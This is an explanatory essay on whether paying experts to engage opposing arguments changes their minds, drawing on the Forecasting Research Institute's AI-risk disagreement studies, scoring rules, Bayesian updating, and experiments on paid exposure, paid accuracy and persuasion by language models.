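# Paying experts to engage opposing arguments, and whether it changes their minds

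## What is being paid for, and the dispute that attracted the money

Since 2022, philanthropic funders have paid people to argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, hoping to learn why informed people disagree about it so widely. Outside this dispute, scientists with rival theories have run joint experiments, and sponsors have offered cash for the best case against something they believe. But much of the money has gone to the AI dispute, and its participants have recorded their beliefs as numbers, so it is a good place to look for changes of mind.

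In April 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who feared it might. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median skeptic initially put the chance at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. Individual answers ranged from one in a billion to 65%.

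Some of that 250-fold gap comes from recruitment. FRI chose skeptics who had earlier put the risk of extinction below 1%, and sought concerned participants whom it expected to put it above 10%. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says the project "accentuated" the disagreement in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). A larger FRI tournament in 2022 had found a smaller but still large gap of about eightfold. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median skilled generalist put it at 0.38%.

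In its 2023 figures, FRI defined "existential catastrophe" as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million for at least a million continuous years. A plague that killed nine people in ten would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. On a plain reading, neither would a future in which machines ran everything and billions of people lived comfortably with no say in it. That future might well count under the question asked in 2022 by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was about humanity going extinct or drastically curtailing its future potential through loss of control of AI. Because the definitions differ, comparing two people's probabilities may not show whether they disagree.

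### Putting a number on a belief

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and it need not come from data. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, explain their credences as betting odds they consider fair, meaning that they would be about as willing to bet for the claim at those odds as against it. For example, someone with a credence of 20% would be as willing to buy as to sell, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim turns out true. Beckstead and colleagues add that their figures are not based on a detailed, well-confirmed model.

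People have some feel for the difference between 20% and 40%, at least from weather forecasts, but hardly anyone has practice telling 0.1% from 0.01%. Karger concedes that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts at such low probabilities, and that the published figures may be too high or too low. The case for collecting them anyway is that legislators who hold hearings on AI already rely on some guess about the danger, usually unspoken, and a stated number gives others something definite to reject. Karger compares the exercise to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run for decades. The comparison is generous, because inflation forecasters find out within a year or so whether they were right.

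A single credence also doesn't show the reasons behind it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2070, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe if it does. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that it arrives by then, and a 50% chance of a catastrophe if it does. If nothing but AGI could cause the catastrophe, each has a credence of 5% in it (0.5 × 0.1 for Ann, 0.1 × 0.5 for Ben). A survey would record them as agreeing, even though they disagree about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be.

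Ann's 10% and Ben's 50% are conditional forecasts, meaning the probability a person gives to one event assuming that another has happened. FRI asked its participants for many of these, such as how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if a certain event has happened by 2030. Comparing the answer with the probability the person gives without that assumption shows how much their belief depends on the event. It does not show that the event would cause anything. For example, a fire is more likely if the alarm is ringing, but the alarm doesn't cause the fire.

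Two sorts of people supply most of these numbers. One is the superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now FRI's chief scientist, made the term famous through tournaments on world politics. The year 2100 is much further off than the dates covered by most of the questions used to test superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence on this kind of forecasting covers horizons of two years or less, and in one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters the average question stayed open for 214 days.

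A domain expert is someone with specialist knowledge of the subject, though FRI has used the label loosely. Its 2022 sample, which covered several kinds of risk, ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. Several of the concerned participants in 2023 also had strong forecasting records. Knowing who is a superforecaster and who is an expert doesn't settle whom to believe about the end of the century, because superforecasters earned their records on a different kind of question and most experts have no forecasting record.

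### What the money can buy

The simplest arrangement is to pay for an argument. In a bounty, a sponsor pays anyone who supplies a good counterargument or finds an error, and the sponsor usually decides who qualifies. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large American grantmaker, offered $225,000 for six essays on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. A panel of its own employees judged the entries, and two-thirds of the marks depended on whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs.

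A sponsor can instead pay people to spend time engaging with an opponent. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views receive support for a joint project. They agree in advance how to test or examine their dispute and judge it by the evidence they agreed on, often with a neutral moderator overseeing the work. The usual protocol also requires each side to show that it can state the other's position fairly. A double crux is a smaller exercise in which two people talk until they find a question whose answer would change both their minds. Any payment covers their time, and they decide for themselves whether they have found such a question. The payment does not depend on who wins in either case.

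Forecasting prizes buy accuracy. Forecasters earn more the closer their credences come to what happens, under a formula that the sponsor fixes beforehand. Finally, a wager buys a position backed by the bettor's own money. Two people who disagree each put up a stake, and the loser pays the winner once the outcome is known, with an arbiter ruling if the wording proves ambiguous. A wager doesn't need a sponsor, but onlookers still learn something from both people's willingness to bet.

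A selfish participant would behave differently under each of these arrangements. The essayist gains by persuading the judge, whatever the essayist believes, and the collaborator gains by turning up. The forecaster gains by being honest, but only if the sponsor has chosen the right formula.

An obvious payment formula can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will pass some test this year. The sponsor pays $100, less $1 for every percentage point between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 100 if the system passes and 0 if it does not. An honest forecast of 20% earns $20 with probability 0.2 and $80 with probability 0.8, for an expected $68. A forecast of 0% earns nothing with probability 0.2 and $100 with probability 0.8, for an expected $80, which is $12 more than the honest forecast.

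A proper scoring rule removes the temptation, because it is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting their honest credence. The best-known example uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a fraction, and the outcome, written as 1 or 0. Suppose the sponsor now pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) to the same forecaster, whose true credence is still 20%.

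| Forecast reported | Pay if the system passes | Pay if it does not | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $100.00 | $80.00 |
| 5% | $9.75 | $99.75 | $81.75 |
| 20% (honest) | $36.00 | $96.00 | $84.00 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |

A forecaster always gets the lowest expected Brier score by reporting their true credence. If the true credence is *q* and the report is *r*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². The report doesn't affect the first term. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* equals *q*.

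Because that cost grows with the square of the misstatement, small misstatements cost almost nothing. A forecaster whose credence is 0.1% but who reports 1% expects to lose $100 × 0.009², or about eight-tenths of a cent. Anyone who cares at all how the number will look to colleagues has a stronger motive than that. Other proper scoring rules carry larger penalties for confident misses, but they all pay out only once the answer is known. For questions about 2100, most of today's forecasters will be dead by then, and if the answer is yes, there may be no one alive to make the payment.

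### Who pays, and what the payers believe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designs and runs the studies, and Open Philanthropy supplied much of the money. *About FRI* lists the institute's work on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk, including methods for rewarding truthful forecasts about the distant future. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has helped its founding partners, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion, mostly to causes unrelated to forecasting, such as global health (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

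Open Philanthropy's support for this kind of research included $150,000 in March 2023 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk, according to *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project*, a record from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the 2022 tournament specifically, but it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) later research and then gave FRI a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the tournament, according to Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists another $10.08 million in February 2025. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its dedicated Forecasting Fund at the end of March 2026 but still makes some forecasting grants through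 its other funds.

These sums are small compared with the spending that depends on the answer. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. An argument that showed even a tenth of the 2026 spending was a mistake would be worth $100 million to the funder. The Future Fund reasoned the same way in 2022, when it offered up to $1.5 million for a single analysis. Beckstead and colleagues wanted to know quickly whether "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and also whether they should be spending more.

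A funder with that much at stake is not neutral, though. The employees who judged Open Philanthropy's contest started with estimates of roughly 5% to 50% for the probability of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Open Philanthropy also funded the 2023 project, and its staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned side. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit to having been wrong about it. They therefore planned a second jury, made up of superforecasters, who could recommend prizes for entries the Fund had passed over. FTX went bankrupt before the plan could be tested. None of this proves that the money biased the results, but for any of these payments it is useful to know who picked the participants and who judged them.

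Anyone considering spending money this way would want to know whether paid engagement changes experts' minds, and which payments reveal what a disagreement depends on. A payment may do one without the other. An essay may shift a reader who could not say which part was persuasive, and two opponents may find out exactly which future event would divide or unite them without changing their credences.

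## What counts as changing one's mind, and how much change to expect

People say that someone has changed their mind when that person has become more or less confident in a claim, conceded a point in public, come to understand the opposing case without finding it any more convincing, or started to act differently. Paying an expert can produce one of these changes without the others.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of the team think it too risky to publish, because someone could build a weapon from the discovery. One member disagrees, because publication could also help people develop defences. Since any member could release the news alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about releasing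 it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore argue that the dissenter should hold back, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A dissenter who follows this advice has changed their conduct but not their credence. They may be able to recite the majority's reasons perfectly, and may never say in public that the majority was right.

At the end of its 2023 project, FRI asked both groups for the best three arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and skeptics knew that concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to make advanced AI safe. Yet the median skeptic's forecast had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it, and some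 participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

Even a large change in someone's credence may not change how they act. One of the skeptics thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance. A funder who persuaded that skeptic to go from 1% to 25% would not have changed what the skeptic wanted governments to do.

### Measuring the size of a move

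Suppose one person's credence in a claim falls from 50% to 45%, and another's from 1% to 0.5%. The first drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but the second halves the person's estimate and would take stronger evidence to justify.

The change in a person's log-odds measures the strength of the new evidence. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 50% is odds of 1, and a credence of 1% is odds of 1/99. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true to the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the same evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, wherever they started, provided they agree on that ratio.

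| Move | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 45% (invented) | −5 | −0.20 | 1.2 times as likely if the claim is false |
| 1% to 0.5% (invented) | −0.5 | −0.70 | 2.0 times as likely if the claim is false |
| 25% to 20% (median concerned participant) | −5 | −0.29 | 1.3 times as likely if the claim is false |
| 0.10% to 0.12% (median skeptic) | +0.02 | +0.18 | 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true |

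In FRI's project, one group's median moved 250 times as far as the other's in percentage points, but the two moved by fairly similar amounts in log-odds. The groups also seem to have converged more in percentage points, where the gap between their medians shrank by about a fifth, than in log-odds, where it shrank by only about 8%.

Percentage points are usually the better guide to decisions, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. Log-odds are better for judging how persuasive someone found an argument, but they can exaggerate changes near zero. The lowest forecast among the skeptics rose from one in a billion at the start to one in a million at the end. That is an increase of 6.9 in log-odds, more than the initial gap of 5.8 between the median skeptic and the median concerned participant, but it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on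 it.

### How much movement to expect

On average, a coherent person should expect an argument not to move them at all. Coherent here means that the person's credences obey the laws of probability, and that on learning something they adopt the credence they already held on the supposition that it was true. Let *H* be the disputed claim and *E* something the person may learn. Then:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* given *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*H* given not *E*)

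The left side is the person's present credence. The right side is their expected future credence, which is the average of the two credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. The two sides are equal, even if there are more than two things the person might learn. If they expected their credence to rise on average, it should already be higher.

People can still predict which way their confidence will probably move, as Joe Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, explained in a 2023 essay. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. Your confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points. The average change is zero, even though your confidence will very likely rise.

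Some skeptics about AI should even expect to become more worried. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace in which you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. You also think there is a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so one mile ahead. So there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your credence will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably harmless is in a similar position as AGI gets closer, but they can't coherently expect their credence in disaster to jump to 50%.

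Carlsmith had published an estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and used this kind of reasoning to check it. The same report gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together, the two figures imply about an 8% chance that such systems, once built, lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened on encountering such a system than an 8% chance would warrant, and decided that the 5% estimate had been too low.

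Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, limits the rule to people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. In one counterexample Briggs discusses, a magician named Persi is so eloquent that he can convince you he knows how a coin toss came out. You may be sure that he will convince you, but that is no reason to believe him now. Similarly, a skeptic about to spend two months with skilled advocates might expect to come away more worried without having any reason to be more worried today.

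The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* that real beliefs often move in predictable directions. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* quotes and disputes his example of two books he owned, one by Steven Pinker and one by Thomas Piketty. Dorst could tell beforehand that Pinker's book would make a reader more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty's would make a reader less optimistic. If a sponsor can predict which way a reading list will push people, a shift in that direction is weak evidence that the list's arguments are good.

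Pruss (2023) describes another oddity, from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable technician will arrive after 8:00 am and no later than 4:00 pm, and you think morning and afternoon equally likely. At some moment after 8:00, the technician will not yet have come. You will then have ruled out part of the morning, so your credence in the afternoon will have gone up. You can be sure in advance that you will see this rise, but not when. A researcher can therefore avoid the problem by fixing the date of the second survey beforehand instead of repeating the survey until the numbers go up.

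The expected-update rule also limits how likely a big increase can be. Suppose a skeptic is at 0.1%, and let *p* be the chance they give to later being at 1% or above. Those futures contribute at least *p* × 1% to the skeptic's expected credence, and the other futures can't contribute less than zero. The total has to equal 0.1%, so *p* can be at most 10%. It reaches 10% only if the skeptic ends up certain of safety in all the other futures. If they end up at 0.05% instead, *p* is at most about 5%. In general, as Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their credence will rise *x*-fold.

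So a skeptic who expects to move very little is not necessarily stubborn. A concerned participant at 25% has much more room to move, and could coherently see up to a 79% chance of later being at 5% or below. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) generalize this point in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They sum the squared changes in a person's credence until the answer is known, and show that the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*) for someone who starts at *p* and updates correctly. That is 0.1875 for someone starting at 25% and about 0.001 for someone starting at 0.1%, so the person at 25% should expect nearly 190 times as much movement by this measure.

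These limits apply to how much a person can expect their own beliefs to change. Someone who thinks the real risk is 20% can coherently expect the skeptic's estimate to change a lot once the evidence comes in, and can reasonably ask why it hasn't yet.

### Whether rational people can go on disagreeing

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) considers two people with the same priors, meaning the same credences before either of them sees any evidence. Each then learns different things and arrives at a posterior, the credence they hold after taking account of what they learned. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

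For example, suppose Clara and Dan both start at 50% on some claim, and each privately runs an independent test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Clara's test comes out positive and Dan's negative, so she moves to 80% and he moves to 20%. When Clara announces her 80%, Dan can work out that her test was positive. The two results cancel, so he moves to 50%. When he announces that, Clara can work out that his test was negative, and she moves to 50% too, so they reach agreement by sharing only their credences.

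The proof averages over every situation that is still possible given Clara and Dan's common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that Clara's credence is 80%, it is 80% in all of those situations, so their shared prior must give the claim an 80% probability across the set. If Dan's credence were 20% in all of them, the same prior would have to give the claim a 20% probability across the same set, which is impossible.

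In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used this result to question whether most disagreements are honest. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they point out that just knowing someone's opinion gives you a powerful summary of everything that person knows. They also acknowledge that Aumann's theorem needs strong assumptions.

Real experts probably don't share a prior. In the 2023 project, the skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Some of this disagreement may come from different evidence about which kinds of reasoning work, but some of it looks like a difference in priors. Even if people have no good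 reason to prefer a prior just because it is their own, that doesn't determine which prior they should adopt.

Common knowledge of posteriors is easier to approximate. FRI's participants discussed their forecasts on a shared platform, so they had a good idea of what the others claimed to believe. But the theorem requires them to know each other's real credences, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this in practice. The theorem also requires both people to update correctly and to know this about each other. Augenblick and Rabin studied how more than 3,000 forecasters updated on nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their credences moved on average about 20% more than correct updating would produce. If practised forecasters update incorrectly, two experts can reasonably suspect each other of doing so. Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular pair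 of disagreeing experts is being irrational.

### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers have asked what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. Conciliationists think both should move substantially towards each other's view. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One arrives at $43 and the other at $45. They have equally good track records, and neither is more tired or has had more wine. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

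In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. In his example, you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races, but you think Horse A won and your friend thinks Horse B did. If you could reasonably remain 70% confident that you were right, you would also have gained some evidence that you are the better judge. Elga thinks it absurd that the disagreement alone could give you such evidence.

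One response is that reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently. Christensen tests this with an example of two doctors who share a seriously ill patient. One is 65% confident in a simpler diagnosis, and the other is 65% confident in a diagnosis that fits the data a bit better. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the colleague's view was just as well supported. Similarly, much of the dispute over AI is about how to weigh theoretical arguments against past experience, and the choice of policy depends on the answer.

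The philosopher Thomas Kelly is the best-known defender of keeping one's view when a peer disagrees. In 2005 he argued that the person who judged the evidence correctly is entitled to keep their view, and the one who misjudged it should change theirs. The obvious objection is that both people think they judged it correctly. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly gives more weight to a peer's opinion, but says it should be considered alongside the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and two peers have misjudged it at 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference takes them both to 80%, and it seems odd that two mistakes could make 80% reasonable.

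Critics also complain that conciliationism would leave people with no convictions, since intelligent friends disagree about almost everything in politics and philosophy. Elga replies that people who disagree about a complicated issue usually disagree about many related ones too, so they never regarded each other as peers on the subject. This description fits the skeptics and the concerned quite well. But it also means that conciliationism gives the least guidance in the disputes where people most want help.

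Weatherson points out that philosophers dispute the equal weight view, so its supporters seem obliged to lose confidence in it. Christensen told an interviewer for 3:16 AM that the disagreement of other good philosophers had made him significantly less confident in conciliationism, though he jokingly admitted that he was probably still a bit more confident in it than it allows. He still defends the view in public, so someone who looked only at his published position would miss his loss of confidence.

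People who accept conciliationism still need to choose a scale. The midpoint between 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6% on a percentage-point scale but about 1.8% on a log-odds scale. FRI's median concerned participant ended above both midpoints, and the median skeptic ended below both.

### What can look like persuasion, or hide it

Surveys before and after a paid argument can show that experts' credences changed, but not whether the arguments or the news changed them. FRI's project took place just after the release of GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers and the public. News can also hide the arguments' effect by pushing people in the opposite direction.

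Regression to the mean is another possibility. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, because the first answer was partly a matter of chance. FRI chose its skeptics for the low forecasts they had given in 2022, so their later forecasts could have risen for this reason alone. However, FRI asked everyone for a new forecast at the start of the project, and much of the drift should have happened by then. An apparent change can also be the correction of an error, as when one skeptic raised a forecast just to fix a typo.

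Participants may want to please the organiser. FRI asked them to look for questions that would change their minds, and its staff moderated and recorded most of the calls. This could encourage participants to report a token change. Loyalty to their own side could also discourage them from admitting a real one. Participants also reported their own reasons for changing, and people don't always know why their beliefs changed.

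Dropout can shift a group's average without anyone changing their mind. If five people give a probability of 1% and five give 0.1%, the average is 0.55%. If the five at 0.1% drop out, the average rises to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a complaint that people posted fewer comments and messages as FRI's 2022 tournament went on.

Averages can also hide individual changes that cancel out. Five of the eleven skeptics in the 2023 project raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting the person with the typo. The group's median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but its mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the direction of the change depends on which average one uses.

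A comparison group would help with some of these problems. Researchers could ask similar people the same questions on the same dates without paying them to argue, then compare how much the two groups moved. News and regression to the mean should affect both groups about equally. In FRI's 2023 project, all 22 participants took part in the arguments, so there was no comparison group.

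## What money changes: exposure, honest reporting and belief

A payment can change what people look at, what they say they believe, or what they actually believe. Someone paid to read the case against their view may remain unconvinced, and someone paid to answer accurately may admit to a belief they already held. A funder who wants to change minds needs beliefs to change, but one who wants to know what experts really think may be satisfied with more honest answers.

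Researchers can separate money's effects on exposure, honest reporting and belief by varying what they pay for. For example, to test whether an essay changes people's beliefs about a factual question, they could offer a random half of the participants $20 to read it, then quiz everyone on its contents. If the people who got the offer do better on the quiz, the offer increased exposure. Next, the researchers ask everyone the factual question and promise a random half of each group a bonus for a correct answer. Because the bonus is assigned at random, the essay can't explain a difference between people with the bonus and people without it. The researchers then test whether the essay changed beliefs by comparing readers and non-readers among the people with the bonus, who all had the same reason to be honest. In practice, experiments usually vary only one of these payments.

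### Paying people to look

Many people will give up a small amount of money to avoid hearing from the other side. In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) recruited 202 Americans online and asked whether they supported same-sex marriage. Participants could read eight statements against their own view for a chance to win $10, or eight statements they agreed with for a chance to win $7. Of the participants, 63% chose the $7 draw, with almost no difference between supporters and opponents. When the researchers repeated the study with 245 people, 62% chose the $7 draw.

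The sacrifice was smaller than it looks. The researchers didn't tell people their chances of winning, and to someone who guessed 1 in 100, the bigger prize was worth only three cents more. Participants also couldn't choose neutral statements, so some may have been seeking agreement more than avoiding dissent. The study recorded a single choice, which can't show whether the reluctance lasts. In a later survey by Frimer and colleagues, though, American voters found hearing from the other side's supporters about as appealing as taking out the trash. They also felt less well informed about their opponents than about their allies, so boredom with familiar arguments doesn't explain their reluctance.

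In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid people to look at opposing views for longer. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a random group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side, though the researchers didn't tell participants this when they made the offer. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. Participants could earn up to $18 more by completing weekly surveys that tested them on the messages.

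The payments exposed people to opposing messages, since most of those who followed the accounts could answer every question about what the messages said. Republicans offered the money ended the month 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than they would otherwise have been, and Democrats barely moved, so the parties came no closer. The researchers also estimated a shift of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every question correctly, but they got that figure by attributing the whole group's movement to the one in six who complied fully, so it isn't separate evidence of a large effect. Bail and colleagues couldn't tell what had caused the shift, and they reported no later survey to show whether it lasted.

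The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got a different result with television. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that they found 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News willing to watch something else for at least an hour a week. They offered a random 40% of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN, which most of them disliked, for four weeks in September 2020. Those viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, which comes to roughly $350 each over the month. Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they paid only people who passed quizzes on the programmes, and that viewers got an average of 12.4 of 15 questions right.

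Three days after the payments stopped, the paid viewers differed from the unpaid group on several questions that CNN had covered heavily. They were 7 percentage points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. Their trust in Fox fell, but they did not come to like CNN more.

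Two months later, most had gone back to watching Fox, and Lempinen reports that they had also returned to their former opinions. Kalla has described the later data as inconclusive. The events were also becoming old news, so it is hard to know whether people forgot what they had learned, heard it contradicted, or stopped caring about it.

It isn't clear why the television viewers moved towards the other side while the Republican Twitter users moved away. One plausible reason is that CNN told Fox viewers about events that Fox had barely mentioned, whereas the Twitter accounts mostly passed on the opinions of prominent opponents. Other attempts to change what people see have had mixed results. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites both the Twitter result and a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced people's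 hostility to the other party. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers showed 23,377 users about a third less like-minded content during the 2020 election campaign and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

### Paying people to answer honestly

When researchers ask factual questions about politics, Democrats and Republicans tend to give answers that flatter their own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked whether people believe these answers or are cheering for their side. In one of their two experiments, each correct answer improved some respondents' chances of winning an Amazon gift card in a raffle. The gap between the parties was smaller among these respondents than among those who had nothing to gain, according to Marginal Revolution's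 *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013). The raffle gave them no new information about politics, so it can't have changed their answers by persuading them.

A prize for correct answers does little to stop people from picking their party's answer out of loyalty when they have no idea which answer is right. Suppose a question has four options and a correct answer earns $1. Someone who finds all four equally likely expects to earn 25 cents whichever they pick, so picking their party's answer costs them nothing. If the researchers also pay 40 cents for "don't know", picking the party's answer costs 15 cents on average. The researchers also learn something about confidence, because a person who cares only about the money will answer only if they think they have more than a 40% chance of being right.

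Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for both correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between the parties. They concluded that the apparent gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real" and that Americans often recognise their own ignorance.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, studied how people answer questions about the state of the economy, which supporters of the president's party usually describe more favourably. They offered some people money for accuracy and showed others an on-screen message stressing that accurate answers mattered. In a summary quoted by Washington Monthly, Prior says each treatment cut the partisan difference by about half. Since the message involved no payment, the money may have worked partly because it showed people what kind of answer the researchers wanted. On this account, many respondents treat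 a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless something prompts them not to.

It is less clear that the paid answers are people's true beliefs. The money goes to whoever matches the researchers' answer key. A Republican who thinks that a Democratic administration has rigged the unemployment figures can still work out which figure the researchers will mark as correct, and give that answer. The two parties' answers would then converge while their beliefs stayed as far apart as before. But only people with some idea of the official answer can do this, and it can't explain why others switched from their party's answer to "don't know" once they were paid for saying so.

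Some people may not have a settled belief to reveal. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, notes that many political scientists think people construct many of their survey answers on the spot. Someone who calls the economy "worse" for free and "better" for a dollar may have thought about different things each time. Prior and colleagues allow for this by including in their hypothesis both people who already knew a less flattering answer and people who could have inferred it. Paying for accuracy may therefore make people think harder as well as answer more honestly.

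Questions about the future avoid part of the problem, because the researchers don't know the answers yet. But when the outcome won't be known in time to base payments on it, a sponsor may instead reward people for agreeing with a judge or for persuading other forecasters. Those rewards give participants a new reason to say what others want to hear.

### Changing beliefs with evidence

Some of the clearest recent changes in belief have come from conversations in which nobody paid the participants to change their minds. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. Each person rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round chat with GPT-4o, an AI system that the researchers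 had told to argue against the belief using facts and evidence. Among the 955 people in the final sample, confidence fell by an average of 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs.

Boissin and colleagues told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", but the label made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. The researchers infer that the facts persuaded people, and that a human who could produce the same facts as quickly and calmly would do as well, though they doubt that most humans could.

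The experiment is better evidence about the effect of the label than about how much confidence fell. Every participant talked to a system that argued against them, so there was no comparison group that chatted about something else. The researchers also excluded people whose initial confidence was below 50, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean. They took the second rating right after the chat, though three of the researchers had found lasting reductions in conspiracy beliefs in an earlier study.

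In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people defend a randomly assigned side of a political or social question for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. People tended to move towards the side they had just defended, whatever they had thought before, except when GPT-4 knew basic facts about them, such as their age and political affiliation, and could tailor its arguments. Paying people to defend a position may therefore make them more attached to it.

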